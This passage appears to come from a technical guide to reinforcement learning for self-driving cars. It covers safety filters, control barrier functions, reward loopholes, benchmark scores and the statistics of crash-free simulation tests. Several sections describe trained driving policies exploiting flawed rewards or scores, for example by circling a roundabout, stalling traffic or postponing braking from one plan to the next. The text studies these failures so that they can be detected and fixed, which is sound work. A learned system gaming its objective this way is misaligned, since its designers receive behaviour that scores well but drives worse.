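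The researchers presented their results as videos, without collision rates or comparisons with other methods. They call the work a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it used proprietary software and data. The trajectories also cover only one second, but a car travelling at 16 m/s needs two seconds to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². A collision-free trajectory can therefore leave the car unable to avoid a collision afterwards, unless the planner has further rules.

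Fischer and colleagues use a later version of this division for motorway driving. Their planner improves on a starting trajectory, so it usually finds only solutions close to that one. If it starts from its own previous plan, it may keep following the lorry when overtaking would be better. A learned policy supplies a different starting trajectory, which the planner can depart from. The planner can also relax the collision constraints when it would otherwise find no solution. This ensures that the car always has a plan, but it turns the hard constraints back into a penalty for violating them.

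### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, classify filters by how they change the action.

Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Suppose the policy would change lane with probability 0.5, accelerate with 0.2, hold its speed with 0.2 and slow down with 0.1. If changing lane and accelerating are unsafe, the filter removes them and scales up the other two probabilities, so the car holds its speed with probability two-thirds and slows down with probability one-third. This works well for a short list of manoeuvres, because the filter can check each one. Krasowski and colleagues know of no efficient general method for masking continuous steering and acceleration.

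With action replacement, the policy can choose any action, and a filter swaps an unsafe choice for an action known to be safe, such as full braking. The filter needs only one safe action, but the car may brake hard when easing off would have been enough.

Projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² and anything above −0.5 m/s² is unsafe, the car brakes gently at 0.5 m/s². When the filter can change both steering and speed, the designer has to define "nearest". Xu and colleagues' filter treats a change of 1 m/s² in acceleration as equal to a change of 0.32 radians per second in the steering rate. With other weights, the car might steer around a hazard instead of braking.

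Krasowski and colleagues compared the three types on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor drone. All three prevented every safety violation, and replacement earned the highest reward on average. Projection sometimes failed to find a solution because of small numerical errors, so it needed a backup action. However, it is hard to judge passenger comfort from tests on a drone hovering in place, and sudden full braking is a bigger drawback in a car.

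### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a common way to define the safe set for projection. It measures a safety margin h and limits how much of it the car may use up in one step:

h(next step) ≥ (1 − λ)·h(now), with λ between 0 and 1.

Suppose the gap to the lorry is 70 m and the required gap is 58 m, the RSS distance calculated earlier for two vehicles at 25 m/s. With λ = 0.2, at least 80 per cent of the 12 m margin, or 9.6 m, must remain after the step. If the required gap stays the same, the actual gap may shrink by at most 2.4 m. In the next step it may shrink by 20 per cent of 9.6 m, or 1.9 m, so the actual gap can approach the required gap but never fall below it.

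The required gap also grows when the car speeds up. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the actual gap hardly changes, but the RSS distance increases by 1.4 m. The filter allows this acceleration when the margin is 12 m. With a gap of 63 m, the margin is 5 m and may shrink by only 1 m, so the filter reduces the acceleration to about 1.4 m/s².

A poorly chosen margin can make the filter act too late. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 20 m/s and the margin is the distance to the queue. The car covers 2 m per step, so with λ = 0.2 the filter does not intervene until the queue is 10 m away. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop, so no available action can satisfy the condition for long. If its assumptions hold, the RSS distance avoids this problem because it includes the braking distance.

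Xu and colleagues solve the problem with a filter that predicts further ahead. It calculates what would happen if the car took the proposed action for one step and every vehicle then braked to a standstill along its route, and uses the smallest margin in that prediction as h. If braking is safe at the start, it remains an allowed action at every later step, so the filter never runs out of safe actions.

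The filter was tested on ten policies whose training had deliberately been stopped early. Each filter in the table was tested on the same policies in 60 one-minute runs, with 12 or 16 vehicles. A fallback is a switch to full braking along the route.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle steps | Vehicles reaching their goal per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – | 0.87 |
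| Barrier, looking one step ahead | 0.61 | – | 0.91 |
| Replacement with full braking | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Barrier, looking ahead to a standstill | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step in which the filter could find no action that met its condition. Replacement was as safe as the longer-range barrier but used full braking about 20 times as often. The zero collision counts mainly confirm the mathematics, because the simulated vehicles moved exactly as the filter predicted. The vehicles also all ran the same filter and shared their positions and routes without delay.

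### How a filter changes what the policy learns

Filtering out unsafe actions during training prevents crashes while the policy is still poor, but it also complicates the training data. Suppose the policy proposes to accelerate towards a lorry, the filter brakes instead, and the car earns a good reward. The data could pair that reward with either the proposed acceleration or the braking.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training* that which action to record depends on the algorithm. PPO is an on-policy method, so it assumes that every recorded action came from the current policy. It therefore needs the proposed action, and in effect treats the filter as part of the simulated world. Off-policy methods can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose, so they can record the filter's action, such as braking, and learn directly that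 it worked. In both cases, the reward and the next situation must come from the action the car carried out. Krasowski and colleagues found that recording the executed action helped with projection but made training worse with replacement, which changes actions more drastically.

The filter also hides differences between unsafe actions. If it caps acceleration at 1.4 m/s², proposals of 2 and 3 m/s² lead to the same motion and the same reward, so training doesn't favor the smaller one. And if the filter prevents every collision, the collision penalty never applies. The policy can then learn to depend on the filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) tested this on a simulated task of reaching a goal among obstacles. A policy trained with the filter but no safety term in the reward performed well while the filter was on, but much worse without it. Adding the safety term during training produced a policy that could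 reach the goal without the filter.

The usual remedy is to penalise interventions. Krasowski and colleagues found that even a fixed penalty for each intervention improved the reward and made interventions less frequent. In drone experiments, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got the best results with a penalty proportional to the square of the correction, so a correction of 2 m/s² is penalised four times as much as one of 1 m/s². Such a penalty gives the policy a measure of how unsafe its proposed action was without letting the car crash.

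However, an intervention penalty is a shaping reward, and it can change which policy is best. If the filter blocks some actions that are in fact safe, the penalty teaches the policy to avoid those too. A designer who will always keep the filter on could omit the penalty, but the car may then keep moving towards the lorry while the filter keeps pushing it back. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe this oscillation, known as chattering, as a common problem when a controller is designed without accounting for its filter. A small penalty is therefore useful even if the filter always stays on.

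### The same policies with and without a filter

Xu and colleagues also used their ten unsafe policies to compare training with and without a filter. They trained each policy further on each of the two maps, giving 20 runs per method, and then tested it with the filter switched off. Before this extra training, the policies had 0.89 collisions per kilometre in the same test.

| Further training | Collisions per km during training | Collisions per km afterwards, no filter |
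|---|---|---|
| No filter, penalty for low TTC | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| No filter, penalty based on the long-range barrier | 0.96 | about 0.04 |
| One-step barrier filter, intervention penalty | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Long-range barrier filter, intervention penalty | 0 | 0.04 |

After the policies were trained with the long-range filter, the number of vehicles reaching their goal rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second, so the policies did not become safer by stopping. When the filter was switched back on, it changed 6.1 per cent of their actions, compared with 13.7 per cent before the extra training.

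The second row shows that policies trained without any filter became just as safe when the penalty used the same long-range prediction. The final improvement therefore seems to come from a penalty that reflects how unsafe the policy's actions are, while the filter's contribution was to prevent collisions during training. No run used the filter without an intervention penalty, so the experiment does not show how much the policies would depend on the filter without that penalty.

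Even the best policies had about one collision every 25 km without the filter, counting a crash between two vehicles as two collisions. They would need the filter on any real road.

### Wrong assumptions and missing rules

A filter relies on predictions of what other drivers will do. If it assumes that the lorry can brake no harder than the car, at 4 m/s², the RSS formula requires a gap of only 19 m at 25 m/s. A car 30 m behind would pass the check but hit the lorry if the lorry braked at 8 m/s². Assuming the worst makes the filter safer and more cautious. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often settle for a weaker guarantee, such as the RSS guarantee that the car will not cause a collision.

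The filter also needs an accurate model of the car it controls. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers removed the tyre-grip limit from a filter. The filter still found a solution at every step and intervened, but it could command turns that the tyres could not deliver. The lowest safety margin fell from +0.29 to −0.05, which means the vehicle left the safe set. An engineer who monitored only whether the filter found a solution would have missed the failure.

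Sensor errors reduce the margin in a similar way. If the car measures the 70 m gap with an error of up to 5 per cent, the true gap could be as little as 66.5 m. The filter should then assume a margin of 8.5 m instead of 12 m and let the gap shrink by only 1.7 m in the next step. This works when the error has a known limit, but not when the sensors miss the lorry altogether, which is why Krasowski and colleagues say that the perception system needs to be verified too.

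Sometimes no action is safe. If another driver cuts in 10 m ahead at 25 m/s, the car is immediately closer than the RSS distance. Xu and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee by assuming that any vehicle that appears later leaves enough room for the car to brake safely. A practical filter needs a rule for these cases, such as braking as hard as possible to reduce the speed of impact, or relaxing the constraint as little as possible, as Fischer and colleagues' planner does.

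A filter can also block too much and leave the car waiting at the roadside. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, there were already no collisions with λ at 0.5, and reducing it to 0.1 lowered the number of vehicles reaching their goal from 1.20 to 1.02 per second. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained inside a filter can still be the best of those that satisfy the safety constraint. However, a filter that defines safety too strictly can still exclude the best way to drive.

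A filter also enforces only the rules written into it. Xu and colleagues replaced 1,264 recorded human drivers at a German roundabout with their filtered policies. There were no collisions, and the median travel time fell by 14 per cent. But the filter had no rule for right of way. Human drivers had a 50 per cent chance of entering ahead of a circulating vehicle when it was 3.9 seconds away, compared with 1.4 seconds for the policies. In one case, a vehicle already on the roundabout had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s to let another in. The ride was also rougher, with about four times as much jerk as human driving, because neither the reward nor the filter penalised jerk.

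## Testing the trained policy and revising the reward

A reward function can seem sound and still produce a car that drives badly. Designers therefore watch how the trained policy behaves, and when a fault recurs, they have to work out whether the reward caused it.

### A test for loopholes

A loophole is unwanted behaviour that earns more reward than the intended behaviour. Knox and colleagues turn this definition into a procedure:

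1. Watch many drives and note a fault that recurs.
2. Write down the same drive without the fault, changing as little else as possible.
3. Calculate the return of both drives.
4. If the faulty drive has the higher return, suspect the reward.

This is the same arithmetic as the crash-against-parked test, applied to something the policy actually does.

Suppose a trained car reaches a roundabout 40 metres across and keeps circling. Its destination is 500 metres beyond the exit. The reward gives 1 point for each metre the car gets closer to the destination, subtracts nothing when it moves away, and adds 100 points on arrival. As with the circling bicycle, only the half of each lap that brings the car closer counts, so a lap earns about 40 points. At 7 m/s, a lap takes 18 seconds. If the drive has six minutes left, the car completes 20 laps and earns 800 points. In the corrected drive, it takes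 the exit and earns 500 + 100 = 600 points. The faulty drive scores higher, so the reward has a loophole. Subtracting 1 point for each metre the car moves away would close the loophole, because a full lap would then earn nothing.

Discounting can reverse the result. With ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, leaving at once is worth about 70 points and circling about 13, because each lap delays the steady progress on the road beyond. The undiscounted sum still reveals a flaw in the reward, since circling could score higher than leaving under a higher discount factor. But if the engineer trained this car with a factor of 0.99, the reward doesn't explain the circling, and the car may not have learned to take the exit.

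Some loopholes limit a policy's performance without making it fail. Under Roach's reward, for example, the car approaches green lights cautiously. Such loopholes are harder to notice because the car still reaches its destination. Exploiting a loophole is usually called "reward hacking" or "specification gaming", names that Knox and colleagues consider unfair because the program has correctly maximised a flawed reward.

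### Faults with other causes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general guide to the field, lists bugs that can look like loopholes in the reward. If the policy does something physically impossible, the simulator may be wrong, and the engineer can check by trying to reproduce the behaviour with a hand-written script. Unstable learning may mean that some of the policy's inputs are wrong, and repeated extreme commands may mean that the simulator is not carrying out the policy's actions.

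*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports on policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested in CARLA, where the cars often ran red lights. The researchers inspected 110 of these violations by hand and found that in about 84 per cent, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. The training reward penalised a car for touching the line during a red light, whereas CARLA also penalises a car that hasn't fully entered the junction when the light changes. These violations therefore came from a difference in how the two simulators defined the offence, not from a loophole in the reward.

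The other 16 per cent were. The stop line in the training simulator covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car pulled into the oncoming lane, drove round the line and avoided the red-light penalty. A line across the whole road would prevent this. Gigaflow, an earlier system with what the researchers believe was a very similar reward, hardly ever ran red lights, and they can't explain the difference. A policy won't necessarily learn to exploit a loophole in its reward, so one well-behaved policy is weak evidence that the reward is sound.

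Stop-sign violations had a third cause. The reward had no term for stopping at a sign, because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs. Of 117 violations the researchers watched, 62 per cent happened when the car had nobody to give way to. In 24 per cent the car gave way but stopped in the wrong place. In the remaining 14 per cent it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

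Simulator physics can also make a policy look safer than it is. According to *Comfort by Construction* (2026), policies trained in simulators such as PufferDrive learn to avoid collisions by braking sharply and steering hard at the last second. The resulting forces are well outside what even aggressive human drivers produce, because the simulators don't limit them. The collision rate therefore depends partly on how much force the simulator allows. The Tartu researchers had a related problem, with cars taking sharp bends at impossible speeds, so they added a limit on tyre grip and varied it between vehicles.

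A designer has to find a fault in the reward before correcting it, and difficult traffic isn't always the best place to look. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for the scenes that best help a designer correct a driving reward. Some of these scenes looked easy by ordinary measures of difficulty. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with only two other vehicles.

Engineers can also alter a scene and check whether the car responds sensibly. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) did this in *PlanT 2.0* with a planner trained by imitation. When they moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite one, the planner still swerved as if the site were in its way. When they removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign, it didn't react to the obstacle. It had learned to respond to the cones, which a score on CARLA's standard construction scenes would not reveal.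 The same check works on a policy trained with rewards.

### The traffic experiment of 2022

A reward that works with a small policy can fail with a larger one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training policies on nine deliberately flawed stand-ins for the true reward in four settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar control and a video game.

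In the best-known case, cars join a motorway from a slip road. A single policy sets the acceleration of the automated cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The policy observes the position and speed of each automated car and of the vehicles immediately in front of and behind it. The true objective is to keep journey times short and accelerations small. The proxy objective replaces journey time with the average speed of all vehicles, which seems to be a similar measure.

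Pan and colleagues trained policies of different sizes with PPO. The smaller networks let the automated cars merge, which slowed the motorway traffic a little. The larger ones stopped the automated cars on the slip road, so the motorway traffic no longer had to make room. Because that traffic far outnumbered the waiting cars, average speed rose. Average journey time also rose, because the passengers on the slip road were stuck.

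The two measures can differ, as this invented example shows. Suppose 20 cars are on a 1 km stretch of motorway and 2 are on the slip road, and the simulation stops after 300 seconds.

| | Motorway cars | Slip-road cars | Average speed | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars merge | 20 m/s | 15 m/s | 19.5 m/s | 52 s |
| Cars stay on the slip road | 25 m/s | 0 m/s | 22.7 m/s | at least 64 s |

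The loophole test would reveal this as soon as someone saw the stopped cars. Making those cars merge, with nothing else changed, lowers the stand-in reward but shortens the average journey.

As the networks grew, the stand-in reward rose, but the true reward dropped sharply at a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this sudden change a phase transition. They graph the gap between the two rewards but do not give a single number for its size. They later labelled 23 policies from this task, 7 as problematic and the rest as acceptable.

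The other traffic rewards gave mixed results:

| Flaw in the stand-in reward | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Average speed instead of journey time | Yes, suddenly |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |

Across all four settings, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. Network size wasn't the only factor, since in one traffic test, letting the policy choose its acceleration more precisely also lowered the true reward while the stand-in reward stayed about the same. The true reward could fall even when the two rewards were positively correlated, as they were in most of the tasks. The correlation was negative only in the merging task with average speed.

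Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies automatically by measuring how far a policy's actions differ from those of a small policy that people have already approved. On the merging task, their three detectors rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one between 53 and 71 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Comparing a policy with an approved one therefore can't replace measuring the true reward.

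The experiment concerned traffic flow, not crashes, and the simulated roads were simple. Four of the nine flawed rewards did no harm, so it doesn't show that larger driving policies are generally worse. But a designer who has checked a reward with a small network has to repeat the checks after enlarging the network.

### Driving policies that exploit a benchmark score

Since 2022, researchers have found similar behaviour in policies trained or judged on public driving scores. The NAVSIM planners that drifted towards the wrong side of the road are one example. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), a study of simulated drivers with an adjustable style, describes another, in which an early version earned a high return for speed by making most of the vehicles stall. The researchers now read that return alongside the share of vehicles that move less than 10 cm in a step, the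 vehicles' average speed compared with the recorded traffic, and how many have left the road after eight seconds.

A score can also leave little room for improvement except on one measure. *AutoDrive-P^3* (2026) reports NAVSIM results in which the recorded human drivers score 94.8 out of 100. They get full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision, 99.9 for comfort, but only 87.5 for progress. A planner can therefore beat the human score only by covering more ground than the human did in the same four seconds. Some of that extra distance may be harmless, but a higher score at this level is not evidence of safer driving.

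The largest reversal comes from a further experiment by Zhu and colleagues. They let the planners drive for four seconds with a new plan every half-second, whereas NAVSIM scores a single plan. The 288 scenes were chosen because another planner had failed in similar ones. They ran each planner twice, once with the usual controller following the plans and once with the simulator moving the car exactly as planned. The table gives the NAVSIM score, from 0 to 1, before and after reinforcement learning.

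| Planner | With controller: before → after | Exact playback: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 0.58 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.45 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 0.63 → 0.79 | 0.69 → 0.49 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.70 → 0.83 | 0.79 → 0.40 |
| NoRD | 0.46 → 0.65 | 0.52 → 0.67 |

After reinforcement learning, three of the four planners did better with the controller and much worse without it. With the controller, the number of times Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27. Under exact playback, without the controller, it rose from 26 to 111.

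In an earlier set of playback runs, 83 per cent of the trained Qwen-Drive's plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But in 196 scenes, every new plan raised the speed that the previous one had set for the same moment, so the car kept postponing the braking. The version trained only by imitation did this in one scene. A test that scores one plan at a time can't detect the problem, because each plan looks reasonable by itself.

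Zhu and colleagues suggest that the controller may smooth out erratic requests whose effects appear under playback, but they haven't isolated the cause. A real car also has a controller, so exact playback is not the more realistic condition. The reversal matters because the gain might disappear with a manufacturer's controller, which will differ from NAVSIM's.

### Tuning by trial and error

Designers commonly respond to a fault by changing the reward and training again. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or terms until the result was satisfactory.

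*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the researchers revised the reward for cars on a three-lane motorway. They initially set a high reward for speed, and the cars accelerated until they crashed. After the researchers lowered it, the cars learned to change lane to avoid collisions, but they kept changing lanes endlessly when the neighbouring lanes were empty. The researchers then added a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane, which encouraged the cars to stay in that lane. The same reward also encourages a car to stay behind a slow lorry, which a designer who looks only at the lane changes would miss.

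Trial and error catches the worst mistakes. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the published rewards, and they think this is probably because designers had already seen and removed them. They object to trial and error because the designer fits the reward to one set of conditions and then uses it in others.

One of those conditions is the learning algorithm. A weight that works with one version of PPO may compensate for a weakness of that version. Jaeger and colleagues found that Roach's reward stopped working with a larger mini-batch. A comparison between algorithms is also unfair if the designer tuned the reward for one of them.

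A reward that works in short training runs may fail in longer ones. Suppose a designer tries ten rewards for 10 million steps each and then trains a policy with the best one for 300 million. If the policy needs 50 million steps to discover a loophole in the reward, none of the ten trials will reveal it. The trials can also miss a loophole that appears only on other maps or in different traffic. A designer can guard against these problems by keeping some scenes out of the tuning process, training a second policy at full length with the same reward but a different algorithm, and testing both policies on those scenes.

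Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for two purposes. The first is tuning a shaping reward that is kept separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the learning method, not the task. The second is correcting the true reward when watching the car changes the designer's view of what good driving is. For example, a designer may see the car merge without a collision but force a cyclist to brake, and realise that the reward has no term for inconveniencing others. Adding that term is legitimate, but doubling the collision penalty because the policy still crashes after 10 million steps is legitimate only if the designer also believes that the old penalty understated how bad crashes are.

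### Inferring the reward from human driving

A designer can use inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that best explain how people drive, instead of choosing them. In the traditional form of this method, the designer lists the terms of the reward and the algorithm infers only their weights.

In the earlier cut-in example, cutting in instead of waiting gains 2.7 points behind a lorry at 20 m/s and 3.7 points behind a tractor at 15 m/s. If one recorded driver waits behind the lorry, that driver's penalty for a near miss must be more than 2.7 points, and if another cuts in from behind the tractor, that driver's penalty must be less than 3.7. If both drivers share the same values, the penalty is between 2.7 and 3.7 points. Real drivers' choices conflict, so the algorithm looks for weights that make the recorded choices likely as a whole.

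Inferring a reward from recorded driving works best for frequent choices, such as following distance and braking. It copies drivers' bad habits along with their good ones, as the headway score derived from NGSIM recordings does. Crash penalties are the hardest to infer because recordings contain very few crashes, and inferring a penalty from cautious behaviour would require knowing how much risk each driver thought they were taking.

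The designer's own reward can also serve as evidence of what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers write a reward with particular scenes in mind, so it is a good guide to what they want in those scenes but may be wrong elsewhere. Their method infers a range of true objectives that could have led the designer to write that reward, and plans cautiously when those objectives favor different actions in a new scene. For instance, a speed reward tested only on dry roads gives little evidence of how fast the car should go on ice.

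Knox and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to check any learned reward without already knowing the true objective, and they consider blind trust unacceptable where safety is at stake. A designer can at least run the paper tests on it, since these need only the returns of a few drives. For example, the reward is wrong if it ranks a crash halfway through a drive above staying parked.

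### Learning from people's judgements

People find it hard to give a drive a consistent number but can often say which of two drives is better. A standard model turns such choices into a reward by assuming that the chance of preferring drive A to drive B depends on the difference between their returns:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G_A − G_B)).

If 73 of 100 people prefer driving two seconds behind a lorry to driving 0.4 seconds behind it, the two-second trip should have a return about 1 point higher. If all 100 prefer a safe trip to a crash, the formula puts no upper limit on the difference in return, so such comparisons can't determine how large the crash penalty should be. To set the penalty, the designer would have to ask about risks, such as whether saving a minute is worth a one-in-a-million chance of a crash.

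A policy can also exploit human judgements that have been turned into a formula. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a planner on the Rater Feedback Score, which comes with a set of Waymo driving recordings. Human raters scored up to three possible paths for each scene, and the planner's score depends on how close its own path is to one of these three and five seconds ahead.

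The researchers identified two loopholes before training. The score ignores the car's position between the two checkpoints, so a plan can wander as long as it is in the right area at three and five seconds. They added checkpoints at one, two and four seconds. The score also counts only the best match among the rated paths, which lets the planner concentrate on whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy. They replaced the best match with an average in which better-rated paths have more weight:

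R = Σ w_p y_p d_p, where w_p = e^(τy_p) / Σ e^(τy_q).

Here y_p is the rating of path p, d_p falls from 1 towards 0 as the plan moves away from that path, and τ sets how strongly the weights favour high ratings. If two paths are rated 9 and 6 and are too far apart for a plan to match both, the original score is 9 for matching the better path and 6 for matching the other. With τ = 0.5, the new rewards are 7.4 and 1.1. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the planner can't change them by choosing a different plan. The researchers still test the planner on the original score, not the new reward.

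Designers can also use human preferences to check a hand-written reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of drives agrees with a person's. According to the paper, the measure is unreliable if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can automate the trial and error of designing a reward. It reads a description of the task and often the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains a policy on each, keeps the best, and sends the model a summary of the results so it can revise the reward function.

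*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots, not cars, with equal amounts of training. In one round of the Eureka method, the model wrote eight rewards for a button-pressing task, and the system trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts and the worst in none, although all eight rewards had passed the initial check. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the model mostly adjusted the weights in the reward instead of rethinking it. Of 30 variations on the methods, only four clearly helped.

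Some robots scored highly without behaving as intended. In tests of walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, but two of the researchers watched recordings of the policies and judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark rewards were at fault in the walking tests, because the researchers could earn similar scores with hand-written scripts that made the robots hop backwards or rock in place.

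Some of the methods use a model that judges success from images of the robot, and the study suggests caution here too. The two human raters' judgements of success matched the benchmark closely on simple handling tasks, with a correlation of 0.78, but only weakly on tasks where force or speed mattered, at 0.36 and 0.26. A headway of 1 second is probably just as hard to tell from one of 0.6 seconds on video. A designer who uses such a model for driving should give it the measured gaps and speeds.

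The loop also has the same weaknesses as manual trial and error, because it selects rewards by how well a policy scores after a fixed amount of training. A full search in the study used 40 training runs. If each run were as long as CaRL's final one, a search of that size would take 40 weeks on the same machine. A designer would have to use shorter runs, which may end before a loophole appears.

Recordings of human driving and human ratings are most useful for setting the weights on comfort, following distance and courtesy, where people make many choices and the stakes of each are low. A language model can reduce the work of writing and testing shaping rewards. The crash penalty needs an explicit decision about acceptable risk, because none of these methods supplies one.

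### What to disclose

Other researchers can repeat these tests only if they know exactly what the policy was trained to do. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. For the paper that introduced CARLA, the first author could say only that the discount factor was probably 0.99.

The missing details can change the meaning of a result. One of the ten studies calculates its reward every 0.1 seconds, but the policy acts and a discount of 0.99 is applied only every 0.4 seconds. A reader who assumed a discount every 0.1 seconds would think that a reward 7 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one, when the correct figure is 28 seconds. In another study, on driving in a crowd, the researchers updated their estimates of future reward without the drives that reached the 120-second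 limit. This made the estimates somewhat too optimistic, and a reader could not learn of the omission from the reward formula.

A complete description includes the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| True reward | Every term, with its weight and units |
| Shaping reward | The same, listed separately, and whether it fades out during training |
| Discount factor | Its value, and how often the algorithm applies it |
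| Termination | Which events end a drive, and how the algorithm treats a time limit |
| Time step | The length of a simulator step and the time between decisions |
| Results | True return and shaped return, reported separately |

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports details that many papers omit. Its simulation uses 0.1-second steps and episodes of 20, 30 or 40 seconds, and its algorithm adds an estimate of future reward when time runs out. A collision ends a car's drive only if that car's collision penalty is at least half the maximum, so some cars keep driving after a crash.

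Papers that report a benchmark score should also identify the version of the scoring program and the controller that carried out the plans. The original and corrected scoring programs for NAVSIM's second version give different scores, so *Vault* (2026) reports a set of results for each and compares planners only when the same program has scored them. The corrected program waives certain penalties if the recorded human driver committed the same violation in that scene.

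Reporting the shaped and true returns separately helps locate a fault. If the shaped return rises during training while the true return falls, the policy is collecting shaping rewards in ways that make the trip worse, and the designer should revise the shaping. If both rise but the car drives worse, the fault is in the true reward. If neither rises, the algorithm has not yet learned the task, and changing the reward may only hide the problem.

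## What simulation studies show about safety

Most papers on reinforcement learning for driving report that the new method crashes less often than the methods they compare it with. The evidence usually comes from a few hundred or a few thousand short simulated drives. Such a test can expose a dangerous policy, but it includes far too little driving to show that a policy is as safe as a human driver.

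### What a crash-free test can rule out

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, tested a car in 50 multi-lane scenarios not used in training. The car drove 600 km without a collision, but a policy with a fairly high crash rate could do the same by luck.

If a policy crashes on a share p of its drives, the probability of n crash-free drives is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. After n crash-free drives, the true crash rate could therefore be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. The same rule gives a crash rate per kilometre if n is the number of crash-free kilometres.

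| Crash-free test | Highest crash rate still compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 50 drives | 6% of drives |
| 200 drives | 1.5% of drives |
| 1,000 drives | 0.3% of drives |
| 600 km | One crash per 200 km |
| 225,000 km | One crash per 75,000 km |

The last row uses the rough estimate given earlier for American 16- and 17-year-olds. Zhang and colleagues would have needed a crash-free test 375 times as long to show that a car crashes no more often than these drivers do.

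The rule assumes the drives are independent. Replaying 50 fixed scenes 20 times each doesn't provide 1,000 independent drives, because a policy that handles a scene once will probably handle it again. The limit also applies only to the policy tested. A second policy trained with the same reward may have a different crash rate.

### The motorway result of 0.1 per cent

In *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a collision rate of 0.1 per cent on a simulated German motorway, compared with 0.7 to 2.7 per cent for four other learned drivers. They used SUMO, a traffic simulator, and adjusted its drivers to match highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Their system uses one policy to decide every two seconds whether to change lane and another to set the acceleration every tenth of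 a second. Both policies lose 100 points for a collision, which ends the drive.

The simulated road is only 420 metres long, so a drive at the car's average speed of 159 km/h takes about nine and a half seconds. Over that length, a collision rate of 0.1 per cent means one collision every 420 km, and 2.7 per cent means one every 16 km.

Fang and colleagues ran 1,000 drives in a separate test with sudden braking. If the ordinary test also had 1,000 drives, the collision rate of 0.1 per cent represents a single collision. The 95 per cent upper limit for one collision in n drives is about 4.7/n, so the true rate could be as high as 0.47 per cent. The comparator with a rate of 0.7 per cent would have had seven collisions. Two equally safe policies would produce a split at least as uneven as one to seven about 7 per cent of the time, so this difference could be due to chance. The differences from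 the other three comparators are too large to be due to chance.

Their own variants show where the improvement came from:

| Driver | Average speed | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 146.6 km/h | 0% |
| Learned policies alone | 152.5 km/h | 3.4% |
| With lane-change suggestions added | 157.3 km/h | 2.6% |
| With predictions of the vehicles ahead also added | 159.4 km/h | 0.1% |

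The learned drivers in this table all have the same reward, so most of the improvement came from better information about the vehicles ahead, not from the collision penalty. The predictions were probably easier to make than they would be on a real motorway, because the simulator moves the surrounding traffic with the same formula that the predictions start from. This is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for how drivers follow one another. A neural network then adjusts each prediction.

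The comparison with the other learned drivers is less informative, because Fang and colleagues ran them with the settings from their original papers instead of tuning them for this road. The learned driver with 0.7 per cent also averaged only 78 km/h. Without the predictions and suggestions, Fang and colleagues' own policies crashed more often than all four of the other learned drivers. The hand-written rules had no collisions and took only 0.8 seconds longer to cover the 420 metres.

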